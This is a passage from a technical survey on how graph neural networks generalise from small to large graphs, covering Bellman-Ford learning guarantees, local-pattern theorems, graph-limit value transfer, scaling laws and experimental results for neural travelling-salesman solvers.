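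Suppose training brings this loss within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value, with $\varepsilon<\eta<1/\big(2M(mL+mK+K)\big)$, where $M$ is the number of nodes in the training graphs that have finite distance labels. Then for every node $v$ of every graph, whatever its size or shape, the output $h(v)$ satisfies

$$(1-M\varepsilon)\,d_K(v)\;\le\; h(v)\;\le\;(1+M\varepsilon)\,d_K(v).$$

The only restriction on the graphs is that their total edge length stays below the large constant that stands for "not yet reached".

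The proof works by counting nonzero weights. A network can run $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford exactly with $mL+mK+K$ of them, which is 10 for two layers, two steps and two-layer MLPs, and no network with fewer fits the training graphs. A near-optimal network must therefore have exactly that many, which reduces it to $K$ steps that each scale an edge length, add it to a distance, take the minimum and rescale the result. The paths with different lengths then force the scaling factors to be nearly correct. Since the proof also gives the lowest possible loss, $\eta(mL+mK+K)$, a developer can check whether a trained network is near-optimal.

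The theorem does not promise that gradient descent gets there, and the penalty that counts weights has no useful gradient. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained a network on two Bellman-Ford steps and also applied it three times in a row to compute six. These are its average relative errors on random graphs with a mean degree of 5:

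| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

For two steps, the error does not grow with graph size even without the penalty, so the minimum operation and the chosen training paths were enough for size generalisation in this case. The penalty matters when small errors compound over repeated use and when the graph structure changes. On a mixture of short cycles, complete graphs and dense random graphs, the test error was 0.6% with the penalty and 28.8% without it.

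Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend this result in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*. They reduce the training set to $K+1$ paths and use a penalty with a gradient, but their network must have exactly $K$ layers and the edge lengths in their training paths grow exponentially with $K$. They also prove a general theorem that a small training loss implies a small error on every input, under two conditions. Every possible input must lie close to some training graph, and a penalty must limit how sharply the network's output can change. The theorem holds because the network's output and the correct answer both change little between a new input and the nearest training graph. Like Nerem and colleagues, they do not prove that gradient descent finds such a network.

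In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the infinite-width setting, a GNN built from trained MLPs executes Bellman-Ford and many other local algorithms without error, with high probability. They train the MLPs on the algorithm's individual instructions. The result requires graphs of bounded degree and algorithms with bounded memory. The training data must also encode the algorithm, so the network carries out a known method rather than discovering one.

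The general theorem of Wittig and colleagues has a counterpart to the bounded-degree requirement, since it does not cover networks that take plain sums of messages on graphs of unlimited degree. For example, every node in a complete graph on $n$ nodes has degree $n-1$, and no finite set of training graphs comes close to every complete graph.

### Local patterns absent from training

The central example in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) is a change in node degrees. The paper describes a node's surroundings by its $d$-pattern. The 0-pattern is the node's initial feature. The $d$-pattern consists of the node's $(d-1)$-pattern and the number of neighbours with each possible $(d-1)$-pattern. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours.

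A GNN with $d$ layers always gives the same output to nodes with the same $d$-pattern. Conversely, for any finite set of $d$-patterns and any choice of outputs, some GNN with $d+2$ layers produces them. A large enough GNN can therefore set the output for each pattern independently, and the training graphs determine the outputs only for patterns that occur in them.

Theorem 5.1 follows almost directly. If a $d$-layer GNN can solve a task with one numerical output per graph, and every test graph contains a $d$-pattern that never occurs in training, then some GNN with at most $d+3$ layers is perfect on the training family and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on every test graph. This GNN gives the correct outputs for the patterns seen in training and different outputs for the rest.

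Theorem 5.2 treats predictions for individual nodes, and unseen patterns need only be rare in training. For any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a GNN that errs on fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training nodes and on a fraction $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ of the test nodes, where

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max_{A:\,P_1(A)<\varepsilon}P_2(A).$$

Here $A$ is a set of patterns, and $P_1(A)$ and $P_2(A)$ are the fractions of training and test nodes that have a pattern in $A$. If 1% of training nodes but 60% of test nodes have such a pattern, a network can be about 99% accurate in training and 40% accurate in testing.

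Both theorems show only that bad solutions exist, which would be true of almost any flexible model. Gradient descent might never reach those solutions, but a small example shows how it can. A one-layer GNN that adds up its node outputs can compute $an+2b|E|$ for a graph with $n$ nodes and $|E|$ edges. To count edges it needs $a=0$ and $b=\tfrac12$. If every training graph is a cycle, then $|E|=n$, and every pair with $a+2b=1$ fits the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from a random start will almost never end at the correct pair. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$, predicts 38 edges for the complete graph on 10 nodes, which has 45.

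Yehudai and colleagues prove that when the training graphs are too uniform, a one-layer GNN learning to count edges reaches, with probability 1, a solution that does not generalise. They add that the correct solution in general does not have the smallest weights, so standard weight penalties do not lead to it. The penalty used by Nerem and colleagues works because they chose training graphs on which the sparsest solution is the Bellman-Ford algorithm.

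For larger networks, Yehudai and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which a "student" GNN learned to reproduce the labels that a "teacher" GNN with random frozen weights gave to random graphs. The student had the same design as the teacher but was wider, so a solution valid at every graph size was guaranteed to exist. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, and the student's error on new graphs from this family was effectively zero.

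- When the test graphs grew to 150 nodes at the same edge probability, the error rose steadily.
- When the edge probability fell as the graphs grew, so that the mean degree stayed constant, the student generalised far better.
- On test graphs with 100 nodes and varying edge probability, the error was lowest at 0.15. The mean degree is then about 15, close to that of the training graphs.

The third result separates the effect of size from that of local structure especially well, because the test graphs all have 100 nodes and differ only in density. Deeper networks generalised worse, as the theory predicts, because longer patterns are more specific and less likely to recur. Training therefore tended to find bad solutions even though a good one existed.

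The theory fits real data less well. Yehudai and colleagues trained classifiers on the smaller half of the graphs in seven molecular and social-network datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. On five datasets, accuracy was 7.3 to 15.5 points lower than on small graphs, but the size of the pattern mismatch did not predict the size of the loss. Accuracy fell 9.6 points on a molecular dataset with a mismatch of 0.16 but did not fall on a protein dataset with a mismatch of 0.48, on a scale from 0 (identical pattern distributions) to 1 (no overlap). *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) still lists as an open question which structural statistics control transfer between graphs of different sizes.

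### Two shifts that come with size

In random graphs with a fixed edge probability, patterns can change thoroughly as the graphs grow. With probability 0.2, the mean degree is about 10 at 50 nodes and about 100 at 500 nodes. No node in the small graphs can have more than 49 neighbours, while practically every node in the large ones has more than 60, so even the 1-patterns have almost no overlap. A GNN that sums messages receives totals roughly ten times larger than in training, and Xu's theory suggests that it will extrapolate linearly. That is correct for counting edges, but there is no reason to expect it to be correct for choosing an independent set.

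Lowering the edge probability to 0.02 at 500 nodes would restore a mean degree of 10, which is essentially what the constant-degree experiment did. A solver cannot change the density, because it is part of the instance. It can average messages instead of summing them, which keeps the aggregated values in range but discards each node's degree, and the greedy rule that always takes a node with the fewest remaining neighbours depends on that degree.

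The change in inputs as problems grow is easier to correct for random cities. Among $n$ uniform cities in the unit square, the typical distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 0.05 at 100 cities and 0.016 at 1,000. In a complete graph, each city's number of neighbours also rises from 99 to 999. Both changes come from how the problem is represented. Multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change which tour is shortest, so a solver can multiply those of the 1,000-city map by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ to restore the typical spacing of 0.05. Connecting each city only to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, such as 10, keeps the number of neighbours constant too.

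The correction has limits even for uniform cities. Rescaled coordinates run from 0 to 3.16, outside the training range, so the network should receive distances or relative positions instead. Cities near the border have neighbours on only one side, and the share of cities within $1/\sqrt n$ of the border falls from about 36% at 100 cities to about 12% at 1,000. Small maps therefore contain the interior patterns that dominate large ones, but in different proportions. This shift is much milder than one that introduces new patterns.

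A clustered map has short distances within clusters and long ones between them, so rescaling by a single factor cannot bring both into the range seen in training. Several solver architectures restrict each decision to nearby cities to help the learned rule extrapolate. Guarantees based on the limits of growing graphs give precise conditions under which a learned rule extrapolates, but Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024) note in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* that it remains unclear how often practical graphs satisfy these conditions.

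The $d$-pattern theorems do not cover routing, because they assume that node features come from a finite set and that edges carry no features. City coordinates are continuous, so nearly every new map contains patterns that never occurred in training, even if the map comes from the training family. If the theorems were applied to routing anyway, they would predict possible failure on all of these maps and could not distinguish the shifts that a solver handles well from those it does not.

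### What carries over to NP-hard problems

The guarantees for shortest paths depend on a recurrence that is exact, short and the same at every size. No such recurrence is known for any NP-hard problem, and one with polynomially many steps would prove that P = NP. The TSP does have an exact recurrence of the Bellman-Ford kind, the Held-Karp algorithm. Let $C(S,j)$ be the length of the shortest path that starts at a fixed city, visits every city in the set $S$ and ends at $j$. Then

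$$C(S,j)=\min_{i\in S\setminus\{j\}}\big(C(S\setminus\{j\},i)+w(i,j)\big).$$

A GNN that aggregates messages by taking their minimum could align perfectly with the Held–Karp dynamic program for the travelling salesman problem, but it would need a node for every pair $(S,j)$, where $S$ is a set of visited cities and $j$ is the last city visited. There are about 5 million such pairs for 20 cities and $3\times10^{31}$ for 100.

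Kluk and Nederlof (2025), in *Lower bounds on pure dynamic programming for connectivity problems*, recall that no recurrence using only minimums and additions can be substantially smaller than Held-Karp, which has exponential size. Finding shortest paths between all pairs of nodes takes only about $n^3$ such operations. The lower bound for Held-Karp does not assume P ≠ NP. A trained network can also subtract and multiply, so the bound applies to the approach that worked for Bellman-Ford but not to neural networks in general. *Approximation Limitations of Pure Dynamic Programming* (2020) proves that for some problems even approximate recurrences of this type need more than polynomial size.

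Knapsack, the NP-hard problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited capacity, is a partial exception. The framework of Wittig and colleagues covers its standard recurrence, and a network can in principle extrapolate from small capacities to arbitrarily large ones. But the network needs one layer per item, so the guarantee holds only while the number of items stays bounded and does not cover extrapolation to more items, which is the harder case.

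The rules that a network of fixed size can extrapolate reliably are therefore heuristics. He and Vitercik (2025), in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, align a GNN with a classical approximation algorithm for problems such as minimum vertex cover, the task of finding the lightest set of nodes that touches every edge. In each round, every node divides its remaining weight equally among its uncovered edges. Each of these edges is assigned the smaller of the two shares from its endpoints, and each node's weight falls by the total assigned to its edges in that round. Nodes with no weight left join the cover. The resulting cover weighs at most twice the optimum.

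The GNN takes a minimum at the edges and a sum at the nodes, which matches the structure of the algorithm, and He and Vitercik prove that some setting of the weights reproduces the algorithm exactly. This again shows only that such weights exist, not that training finds them. Computing the equal share requires division, which is not linear, so the argument of Xu and colleagues does not guarantee that a trained MLP will compute it correctly outside the training range.

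A heuristic's guarantee may also be too weak to be useful. The nodes outside a vertex cover form an independent set, but a cover within a factor of two of the smallest may leave that set empty. If the smallest cover of a 100-node graph has 50 nodes, for example, a cover of all 100 meets the guarantee. In the TSP, a network that executed the nearest-neighbour rule exactly would extrapolate perfectly and still produce tours about 25% too long, the gap that Ba and colleagues measured for the rule itself. There are better heuristics to align with, such as Arora's approximation scheme for cities in the plane. It is a recurrence with polynomially many subproblems, although their number becomes impractical when the allowed gap is small.

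He and Vitercik train a network to imitate an algorithm, and they add optimal solutions of small instances to the training signal. The network finds lower-weight covers than the algorithm does, including on larger graphs and on graph types absent from training. No theorem guarantees this improvement. The network learned it from small examples, and unlike with the minimum and the sum, the architecture does not force it to hold at other sizes.

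## Guarantees for transfer from small to large graphs

The guarantees for shortest paths start from a known algorithm and show that a suitably trained network must reproduce it. Other theoretical results cover what transfers from small graphs to large ones when there is no algorithm to reproduce. They support three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

- Stability: a network with fixed weights gives similar outputs on a small graph and a large graph that resemble each other.
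- Statistical size generalisation: a model fitted to a finite number of small examples has a small error on larger ones, and the error falls at a known rate as the number of examples grows.
- Value transfer: the correct answer, such as the size of the largest independent set per node, is nearly the same on both graphs. This is a claim about the problem and involves no network.

A network can easily be stable without being accurate. One that outputs 0.4 for every graph is perfectly stable but useless unless the correct answer is near 0.4. A trained network can also fail even when value transfer holds, because it may have fitted the small graphs with a rule that is wrong on large ones.

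### Stable outputs as graphs grow

Comparing a graph of 100 nodes with one of 10,000 requires a notion of similarity that ignores size. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines one by treating a small object and an enlarged version of it as the same object. For example, a graph can be enlarged by replacing every node with $m$ identical copies, which leaves the largest cut unchanged as a fraction of $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. The paper shows that a network transfers across sizes exactly when it both gives matching outputs on an object and its enlargements and has an output that varies continuously with the object.

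The right way to enlarge an input depends on the task. Duplicating the elements of the set {3, 5} gives {3, 3, 5, 5}, which has the same mean but twice the sum. A network that averages is therefore consistent under duplication, while one that sums is consistent under adding zeros instead.

Alokhina and Li (2025), in *From Small to Large*, prove a stability bound for transformers whose inputs are $n$ random samples from a continuous object, such as points on a surface. Up to logarithmic factors, the network's output on the samples differs from its output on the whole object by at most order $n^{-1/(D+2)}+n^{-\rho}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the object and $\rho$ measures how quickly the positional information given to the network converges as $n$ grows. Random-walk probabilities converge, but shortest-path distances may not. For example, if every pair of nodes is joined with probability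 one half, two given nodes are at distance 1 with probability one half, however large the graph. The experiments use point clouds and random graphs, not NP-hard problems.

Limits based on duplicating nodes suit dense graphs, since duplication multiplies every node's degree. In sparse graphs where each node has, for example, at most 10 neighbours, the number of edges grows at most in proportion to $n$. The largest cut divided by $n^2$ therefore tends to zero for all such graphs, so this ratio cannot distinguish them.

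### When the optimal value carries over

Le and Weber (2026), in *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, divide by $n$ instead and study graphs in which no node has more than $D$ neighbours. They ask what information about a graph determines its optimal value. Size and degrees are not enough. A ring of 120 nodes and a graph of 40 separate triangles are the same size, and every node in both has two neighbours. All their $d$-patterns agree, so a GNN that starts from identical node features gives the same output on both. But the largest cut has 120 edges in the ring and 80 in the triangles.

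Their summary of a graph records what assignments of states to its nodes can achieve. An assignment $c$ gives each node one of $q$ states. Its quotient consists of the share $p_i$ of nodes in each state $i$ and the edge weights

$$W_{ij}=\frac1n\,\#\{(u,v):\ uv \text{ is an edge},\ c(u)=i,\ c(v)=j\}.$$

In a ring of five nodes with states 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, three nodes are in state 1 and two are in state 2, so $p_1=3/5$ and $p_2=2/5$. Four of the five edges join different states, so $W_{12}=W_{21}=4/5$. The remaining edge joins two nodes in state 1 and counts once in each direction, so $W_{11}=2/5$. The graph's quotient set contains the quotients of all 32 assignments of the two states to its nodes.

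Many optimal values are maxima or minima over the quotient set. The largest cut per node is the maximum of $W_{12}$. The largest independent set per node is the maximum of $p_1-\tfrac12W_{11}$, where state 1 means "selected". The second term subtracts one node for every edge inside the selection, because dropping an endpoint of each such edge leaves an independent set. For the five-node ring, the assignment above attains both maxima, 4/5 for the cut and 2/5 for the independent set.

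Both objectives are linear in the quotient. Le and Weber call the lowest value of a linear score over all assignments an energy, and they measure the difference between two graphs $G$ and $G'$ by the largest difference $\eta$ between their two-state energies when the weights in the score are bounded. Write $\mathrm{cut}(G)$ for the largest cut of $G$ per node and $\mathrm{ind}(G)$ for its largest independent set per node. For any two graphs of bounded degree, whatever their sizes,

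$$|\mathrm{cut}(G)-\mathrm{cut}(G')|\le\frac{\eta}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\mathrm{ind}(G)-\mathrm{ind}(G')|\le\eta.$$

If a 100-node graph has a largest cut of 130 edges and $\eta=0.02$, then the largest cut of a 10,000-node graph lies between 12,900 and 13,100 edges.

For these two problems the bound is nearly the same as its premise, because the largest cut per node is an energy, apart from its sign. The more substantial result is that a finite list of energies approximates all the others to any chosen accuracy, and the list does not get longer as the graph grows. However, computing the list is in general at least as hard as finding the largest cut.

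### Balanced cuts, small pieces and expanders

Some objectives are not linear in the quotient. For example, a balanced cut splits the nodes into two halves with few edges between them, and can be scored by minimising $|p_1-\tfrac12|+W_{12}$. Le and Weber compare $K_4$, the graph of four nodes that are all connected to one another, with two separate copies of $K_4$. Every energy is the same for both graphs, since a linear score can be optimised in each copy separately and the average per node doesn't change. But the minimum balanced-cut score is 0 on the two copies, with one copy in state 1 and the other in state 2, and 1/2 on the single $K_4$, with all four nodes in one state. Any predictor that relies only on energies gives both graphs the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 1/4 on one of them.

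Linear scores cannot be used to distinguish a single assignment from an average of several. In a single $K_4$, the average of "all in state 1" and "all in state 2" is balanced and cuts no edges, but no single assignment does both. For nonlinear objectives, the transfer bound therefore contains an extra error term, which measures how far such averages can be from the nearest real assignment.

The extra error is small for a graph that breaks into many small pieces, because different pieces can use different assignments. If deleting at most $\varepsilon n$ edges leaves pieces of at most $K$ nodes, then for two states the error is at most

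$$4\varepsilon+\frac{6(1+D)K}{n}.$$

With the best choice of $K$, this is about 0.17 for a single ring of 10,000 nodes and 0.017 for a ring of a million. It tends to zero for any hyperfinite family, meaning one in which, for each $\varepsilon$, $K$ can stay fixed while the graphs grow. Rings, trees, grids and other planar graphs of bounded degree are hyperfinite.

Expanders are the opposite case. In an expander, any set of at most half the nodes has at least $h$ times as many edges leaving it as it has nodes, for some fixed $h>0$, so breaking the graph into small pieces requires cutting many edges. Le and Weber prove that an expander and two copies of it have identical energies at every size, while their balanced-cut scores differ by at least the smaller of $1/2$ and $h/2$. Neural solvers are often tested on random regular graphs, which are typically expanders, but those tests mostly concern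 maximum cut and independent set, which are linear and have no extra error. A test family of connected graphs also need not contain such a pair.

Value transfer also concerns quantities per node, so it does not cover yes/no questions that depend on a small part of the graph. For example, a ring with an odd number of nodes $n$ needs three colours if neighbours must differ, but two are enough after one edge is deleted. That is $1/n$ deletions per node, which tends to zero as the ring grows. Le and Weber prove that no continuous function of their summary of a graph can tell exactly colourable graphs from nearly colourable ones.

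### Predicting the values in experiments

They tested how well the energies predict three quantities per node: the smallest number of edge deletions that makes a graph two-colourable, the largest cut, and the largest independent set. The training set had 72 graphs with 8 to 30 nodes, and the test set had 66 graphs with 120 to 360 nodes. All were rings, paths, ladders, random trees or collections of triangles. The mean absolute errors on the larger graphs were:

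| Predictor | Edge deletions | Largest cut | Largest independent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 exact energies with linear regression | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Trained graph transformer | 0.0046 | 0.0085 | 0.0039 |
| Hand-picked graph statistics with linear regression | 0.0092 | 0.0092 | 0.0060 |

The list of 45 energies excluded the three that equal the targets. Exact algorithms written for each type of graph computed the rest, so the top row shows that energies contain the necessary information, but not that a network can extract it. The transformer received only the graph, with random-walk probabilities as node features. An error of 0.0085 is about three edges on a 360-node graph.

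The transformer generalised to graphs 4 to 12 times larger than any in training, but the test was easy in other respects. The test graphs belonged to the same five types as the training graphs, and all three problems can be solved quickly on these types. The type of graph and its number of nodes determine the answers, except for independent sets in random trees.

Le and Weber also prove that a model predicts well on every graph of bounded degree if it predicts well on a suitable finite set of training graphs, estimates the quotient sets accurately, and has an output that changes only gradually with those estimates. These training graphs can be large. Even for graphs with at most two neighbours per node, their explicit construction at an accuracy of 0.1 uses all disjoint unions of short paths and rings up to a size limit of more than a million nodes. The constants are crude, and a practical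 training set might be much smaller, but the theorem does not explain why 30 nodes were enough in the experiment.

### How many small examples are needed

*Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) studies statistical size generalisation, in which a learner sees $N$ examples of one size and must achieve small squared error at that size and every larger one. The theory covers both sets and graphs.

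Tahmasebi and Weber's guarantee relies on the strong assumption that one rule holds exactly at every graph size. They describe a rule as a weighted sum of graph features, such as the frequencies of small subgraphs, and require the correct weights to be identical at all sizes. Reusing the learned weights at a larger size then gives exactly the same error as at the training size. If the correct rule changed with size, some error would remain however much data the learner had. Tahmasebi and Weber do not show that the optimal value of any NP-hard problem meets this condition.

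The order $k$ of a pattern is, roughly, the number of set elements or edges that interact in it. A learner that uses patterns up to order $k$ has an error of about

$$B(k)+\frac{q(k)}{N},$$

where $B(k)$ is the part of the correct rule that higher-order patterns carry, and $q(k)$ is the number of patterns up to order $k$. For graphs of unlimited size, $q(k)$ grows roughly like $e^{k\log k}$. The learner can therefore afford only orders up to about $\log N/\log\log N$.

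The error bound then depends on how fast $B(k)$ falls. If the decay is polynomial, with $B(k)\le k^{-\tau}$ up to a constant, the error at a fixed size falls as a power of $N$, but the bound for all sizes falls only as a power of $\log N$. If $B(k)$ decays exponentially and fast enough, the error falls almost as $1/N$ even across sizes. There is also a proof that no architecture or training method can improve these rates for the whole class of rules, although particular rules may be easier.

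The table shows what the rates imply for sets of four numbers with $\tau=1$, starting from the error reached with a million examples. The figures omit constants and lower-order terms.

| Reduce the error to | Same size, polynomial decay | All larger sizes, polynomial decay | All larger sizes, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 32 million | 306 million | 2 million |
| one quarter | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 4 million |
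| one eighth | 33 billion | 93,000 trillion | 8 million |

The gap is smaller for graphs, because learning at a fixed size also takes a very large number of examples. With one number per pair of nodes, the fixed-size error falls as $N^{-\tau/(\tau+n^2)}$. For 10-node graphs and $\tau=1$, halving it takes $2^{101}$ times as many examples. The rate across sizes is slow because a single guarantee must cover every training size, including sizes at which many more patterns can occur. Errors growing on larger graphs are not the cause, since the assumption rules that out.

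In a small experiment, Tahmasebi and Weber trained a linear model on random 10-node graphs to predict the expected frequency of triangles from each graph's frequencies of edges, two-edge paths and triangles. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, its predictions became more accurate as the graphs grew, because a larger graph gives a better estimate of each frequency. The target was chosen to follow the same rule at every size.

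### From a predicted value to a solver

Neither paper guarantees that a trained solver will work. Le and Weber leave open whether gradient descent finds networks that satisfy their conditions, and Tahmasebi and Weber assume that training finds the best fit among patterns up to the chosen order.

These guarantees also don't provide a way to find a solution. An exact predictor of the size of the largest independent set could be used to find one, by deleting nodes one at a time and restoring any whose removal lowers the prediction. But on a 360-node graph, one node changes the size per node by only about 0.0028, which is less than the transformer's average error of 0.0039. A prediction accurate enough for a summary statistic can therefore be far too coarse for building the set. On random regular graphs, the largest independent set contains a nearly fixed fraction of the nodes, but the overlap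 gap property still prevents GNNs of fixed depth from finding a set that large when the degree is large.

Tahmasebi and Weber's theory extends to outputs with a value for each node or edge, such as the denoising step of a diffusion model, but only if the correct output also follows one rule at every size. A result for uniform facility location comes closer to covering a solver. In this NP-hard problem, every site costs the same to open, customers travel to the nearest open site, and the solver chooses which sites to open. *Learning to Approximate Uniform Facility Location via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for each size parameter $n$ there are a GNN, a finite training set and a penalty such that a low training loss guarantees accurate opening probabilities on every instance in the corresponding class. The guarantee covers decisions, but the network may differ for each $n$, and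 the theorem does not show that training reaches the low loss.

None of these results covers transfer between unrelated families. Le and Weber's bound is informative only when the two graphs have similar energies, and their theory does not ensure that a ring and a collection of triangles do. Tahmasebi and Weber assume that the data at each size follow matching distributions. The value-transfer theorem is also hard to apply to routing, because it covers objectives built from node states and the edges between them, while whether a set of edges forms a single tour or several separate loops depends on the whole graph.

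## Experiments on routing problems

The theorems about transfer from small graphs to large ones hardly apply to routing, so the evidence there comes from experiments. Most of these train a solver on small maps of uniformly random cities and test it on other sizes or layouts without further training. In the first controlled study, most networks did worse than a simple hand-written rule on 200-city maps. By 2026, networks trained only on 100-city maps found tours within about 1% of the best known length on 1,000-city maps. However, the test maps usually differ only mildly from the training maps, and some of the best results depend heavily on search.

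### The first controlled study

Joshi and colleagues built a single pipeline for TSP solvers and changed one component at a time. Their networks had about 350,000 weights, and most trained on maps of 20 to 50 cities. The test set contained 1,280 uniform maps at each of 20 sizes, from 10 to 200 cities. They compared the networks' tours with Concorde's optimal tours and with those from furthest insertion, a rule that repeatedly takes the city farthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length. The rule needs no training, so a network that produces longer tours than it does at some size is of little use at that size.

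Five otherwise identical networks were each trained on travelling salesman maps of 20, 50, 100 or 200 cities, or on a mixture of 20 to 50. Only the one trained on 100 cities beat the furthest insertion heuristic at 200. The compute budget was too small to train the 200-city network properly. Training on the mixture helped slightly on small maps but transferred to larger ones no better than training on 50 cities alone. In a separate comparison of networks trained by reinforcement learning, furthest insertion beat them all at 200 cities, including one that had continued training on 1.28 million maps of that size.

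The components made little difference at the training sizes and a large one beyond them.

- **Aggregation.** Whether a GNN took the sum, the mean or the maximum of its neighbours' messages did not matter between 20 and 50 cities. On larger maps the mean and the maximum did much better. The sum, whose totals grow with the number of neighbours, did worse than a network with no connections between cities at all.
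- **Normalisation.** Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Its usual form stores the mean and spread of the training data and reuses them in testing, which did worse on large maps than no normalisation. Computing them afresh from the test maps worked better, as did rescaling each city's vector separately. Using the test maps' own statistics leaves the weights frozen, but the tour for one map then depends on the other maps in the same batch.
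- **Connections.** Linking each city to a fixed number of nearest neighbours did not transfer better than linking all cities. Linking each city to the nearest 20% of cities did.
- **Decoder.** Autoregressive decoders transferred much better than heatmap decoders with the same encoder, even when the encoder ignored the connections between cities.

The result on connections fits poorly with the theory of local patterns, which would favour a fixed number of neighbours. With the 20% rule, a city has 10 neighbours on a 50-city map and 40 on a 200-city map, but information can still cross the map in the same number of steps. These encoders had only three layers, so getting information across the map seems to have mattered more than keeping neighbourhoods similar.

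The best training method depended on how the solver built a tour from its probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always moves to the most probable city, networks trained by reinforcement learning did better at the training sizes and at larger ones. With beam search, which keeps the most probable partial tours (here 128) at each step, networks trained on solved examples did better. Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning with their baseline produced very confident choices, while training on solved examples left more probability on alternatives for a search to explore.

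They also doubled the networks' size and trained on ten times as many samples. The networks trained by reinforcement learning kept improving, both on the training sizes and on maps of 100 cities, because training generated new maps throughout. The supervised networks stopped improving because their training repeated the same 1.28 million solved maps.

### Training on 100 cities and testing on 1,000

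Six years later, *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used far more solved maps for supervised training. It trained twelve autoregressive TSP solvers on about 60 million uniform 100-city maps with optimal tours from Concorde, and each network processed every map once. The networks follow LEHD's design and have 6 to 42 layers, vectors of 128 to 512 numbers, and 1.3 million to 144 million weights.

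The tests combine four sizes with four layouts, so 15 of the 16 combinations are new to the networks. Explosion and implosion maps are modified uniform maps. An explosion pushes the cities near a chosen centre outwards, leaving a hole, while an implosion pulls them inwards into a dense clump. Clustered maps concentrate the cities around several centres. The table gives the gaps between the networks' greedily decoded tours and LKH-3's, first for the smallest network and then for the largest.

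| Layout | 100 cities | 200 cities | 500 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.46% / 0.04% | 0.67% / 0.11% | 1.56% / 0.29% | 2.17% / 0.58% |
| Explosion | 0.50% / 0.04% | 0.77% / 0.08% | 1.91% / 0.35% | 3.82% / 0.67% |
| Implosion | 0.90% / 0.10% | 1.42% / 0.28% | 2.91% / 0.75% | 3.51% / 1.02% |
| Clustered | 2.74% / 0.32% | 2.44% / 0.38% | 4.02% / 0.69% | 6.64% / 1.25% |

The largest network stays below 1.3% on every layout at every size. Clusters are its hardest layout except at size 500, where implosion maps are slightly harder.

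The table covers every layout at every size, so it separates the effects of changing layout and changing size, which most tests mix. For the largest network, moving from uniform to clustered maps at 100 cities adds 0.28 points to the gap, and moving from 100 to 1,000 cities on uniform maps adds 0.54. Making both changes adds 1.22 points, about one and a half times the sum of the separate increases. The ratio is nearly the same for the smallest network. A solver that passes separate tests for size and layout may therefore still do noticeably worse on maps that differ in both.

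These results include a correction for size. Attention turns scores into weights that sum to one, so the weights spread more thinly when there are more cities. Luo and colleagues multiply the scores by $\log n/\log 100$, where $n$ is the number of cities in the test map. At 1,000 cities this factor is 1.5, which concentrates the weights again. On 1,000 uniform cities, the correction reduces the smallest network's gap from 4.05% to 2.17%, and the gap of a network with 42 layers and width 128 from 1.59% to 0.87%. It does this without retraining, so nearly half of the error at this size came from one predictable and easily corrected effect. At 200 cities the correction made the smallest network slightly worse.

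### Better on the training family, worse elsewhere

Luo and colleagues recommend adding depth before width, and their tests on uniform instances strongly support this. With about 1.3 million weights, a network of 96 layers and width 32 reaches a gap of 0.99% on 1,000 cities, against 2.17% for 6 layers and width 128. The same change helped LEHD, whose gap at 1,000 cities fell from 3.17% to 1.84% with slightly fewer weights.

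Deeper networks may have this advantage because they depend less on proximity. On 1,000 uniform maps, Luo and colleagues looked at the steps where the correct next city was not among the eight nearest candidates. The smallest network chose correctly about 83% of the time, a wide one with 6 layers about 87%, and a narrow one with 42 layers more than 93%. A good tour of a clustered map must leave each cluster by a long step, so choosing distant cities correctly should matter even more there.

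But depth does not help as consistently when the layout changes. At width 128, the network with 42 layers beats the one with 24 at every size on uniform maps. On the other three layouts, the 24-layer network has the smaller gap in 10 of 12 tests, although one of those is practically a tie:

| Test family | 24 layers | 42 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100 cities (training) | 0.106% | 0.070% |
| Uniform, 1,000 cities | 0.976% | 0.869% |
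| Clustered, 100 cities | 0.584% | 1.126% |
| Clustered, 1,000 cities | 2.185% | 2.489% |

Neither a better score on the training family nor better transfer to larger uniform maps guaranteed better transfer to other layouts. Some of this may be chance, since there was only one network per configuration, but it is still a reason not to choose a solver for clustered maps based on uniform tests.

More training data from the same family improved transfer. The smallest network, trained for 60 rounds on 100,000 maps, had gaps of 1.7% at 100 cities and 5.7% at 1,000. With 60 million maps, the gaps fell to 0.46% and 2.17%. This fits what Joshi and colleagues found when their supervised networks ran out of new examples.

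### Uniform maps with 10,000 cities

In their survey, Ba and colleagues extend the uniform tests to 10,000 cities using solvers published by other groups. Their results for single networks, mostly trained at the smallest size, show how quickly the gap can grow with size.

| Solver | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGL | 0.61% | 2.71% | 6.79% |
| INViT | 1.42% | 5.15% | 6.68% |
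| L2C-Insert | 0.46% | 4.76% | 7.76% |
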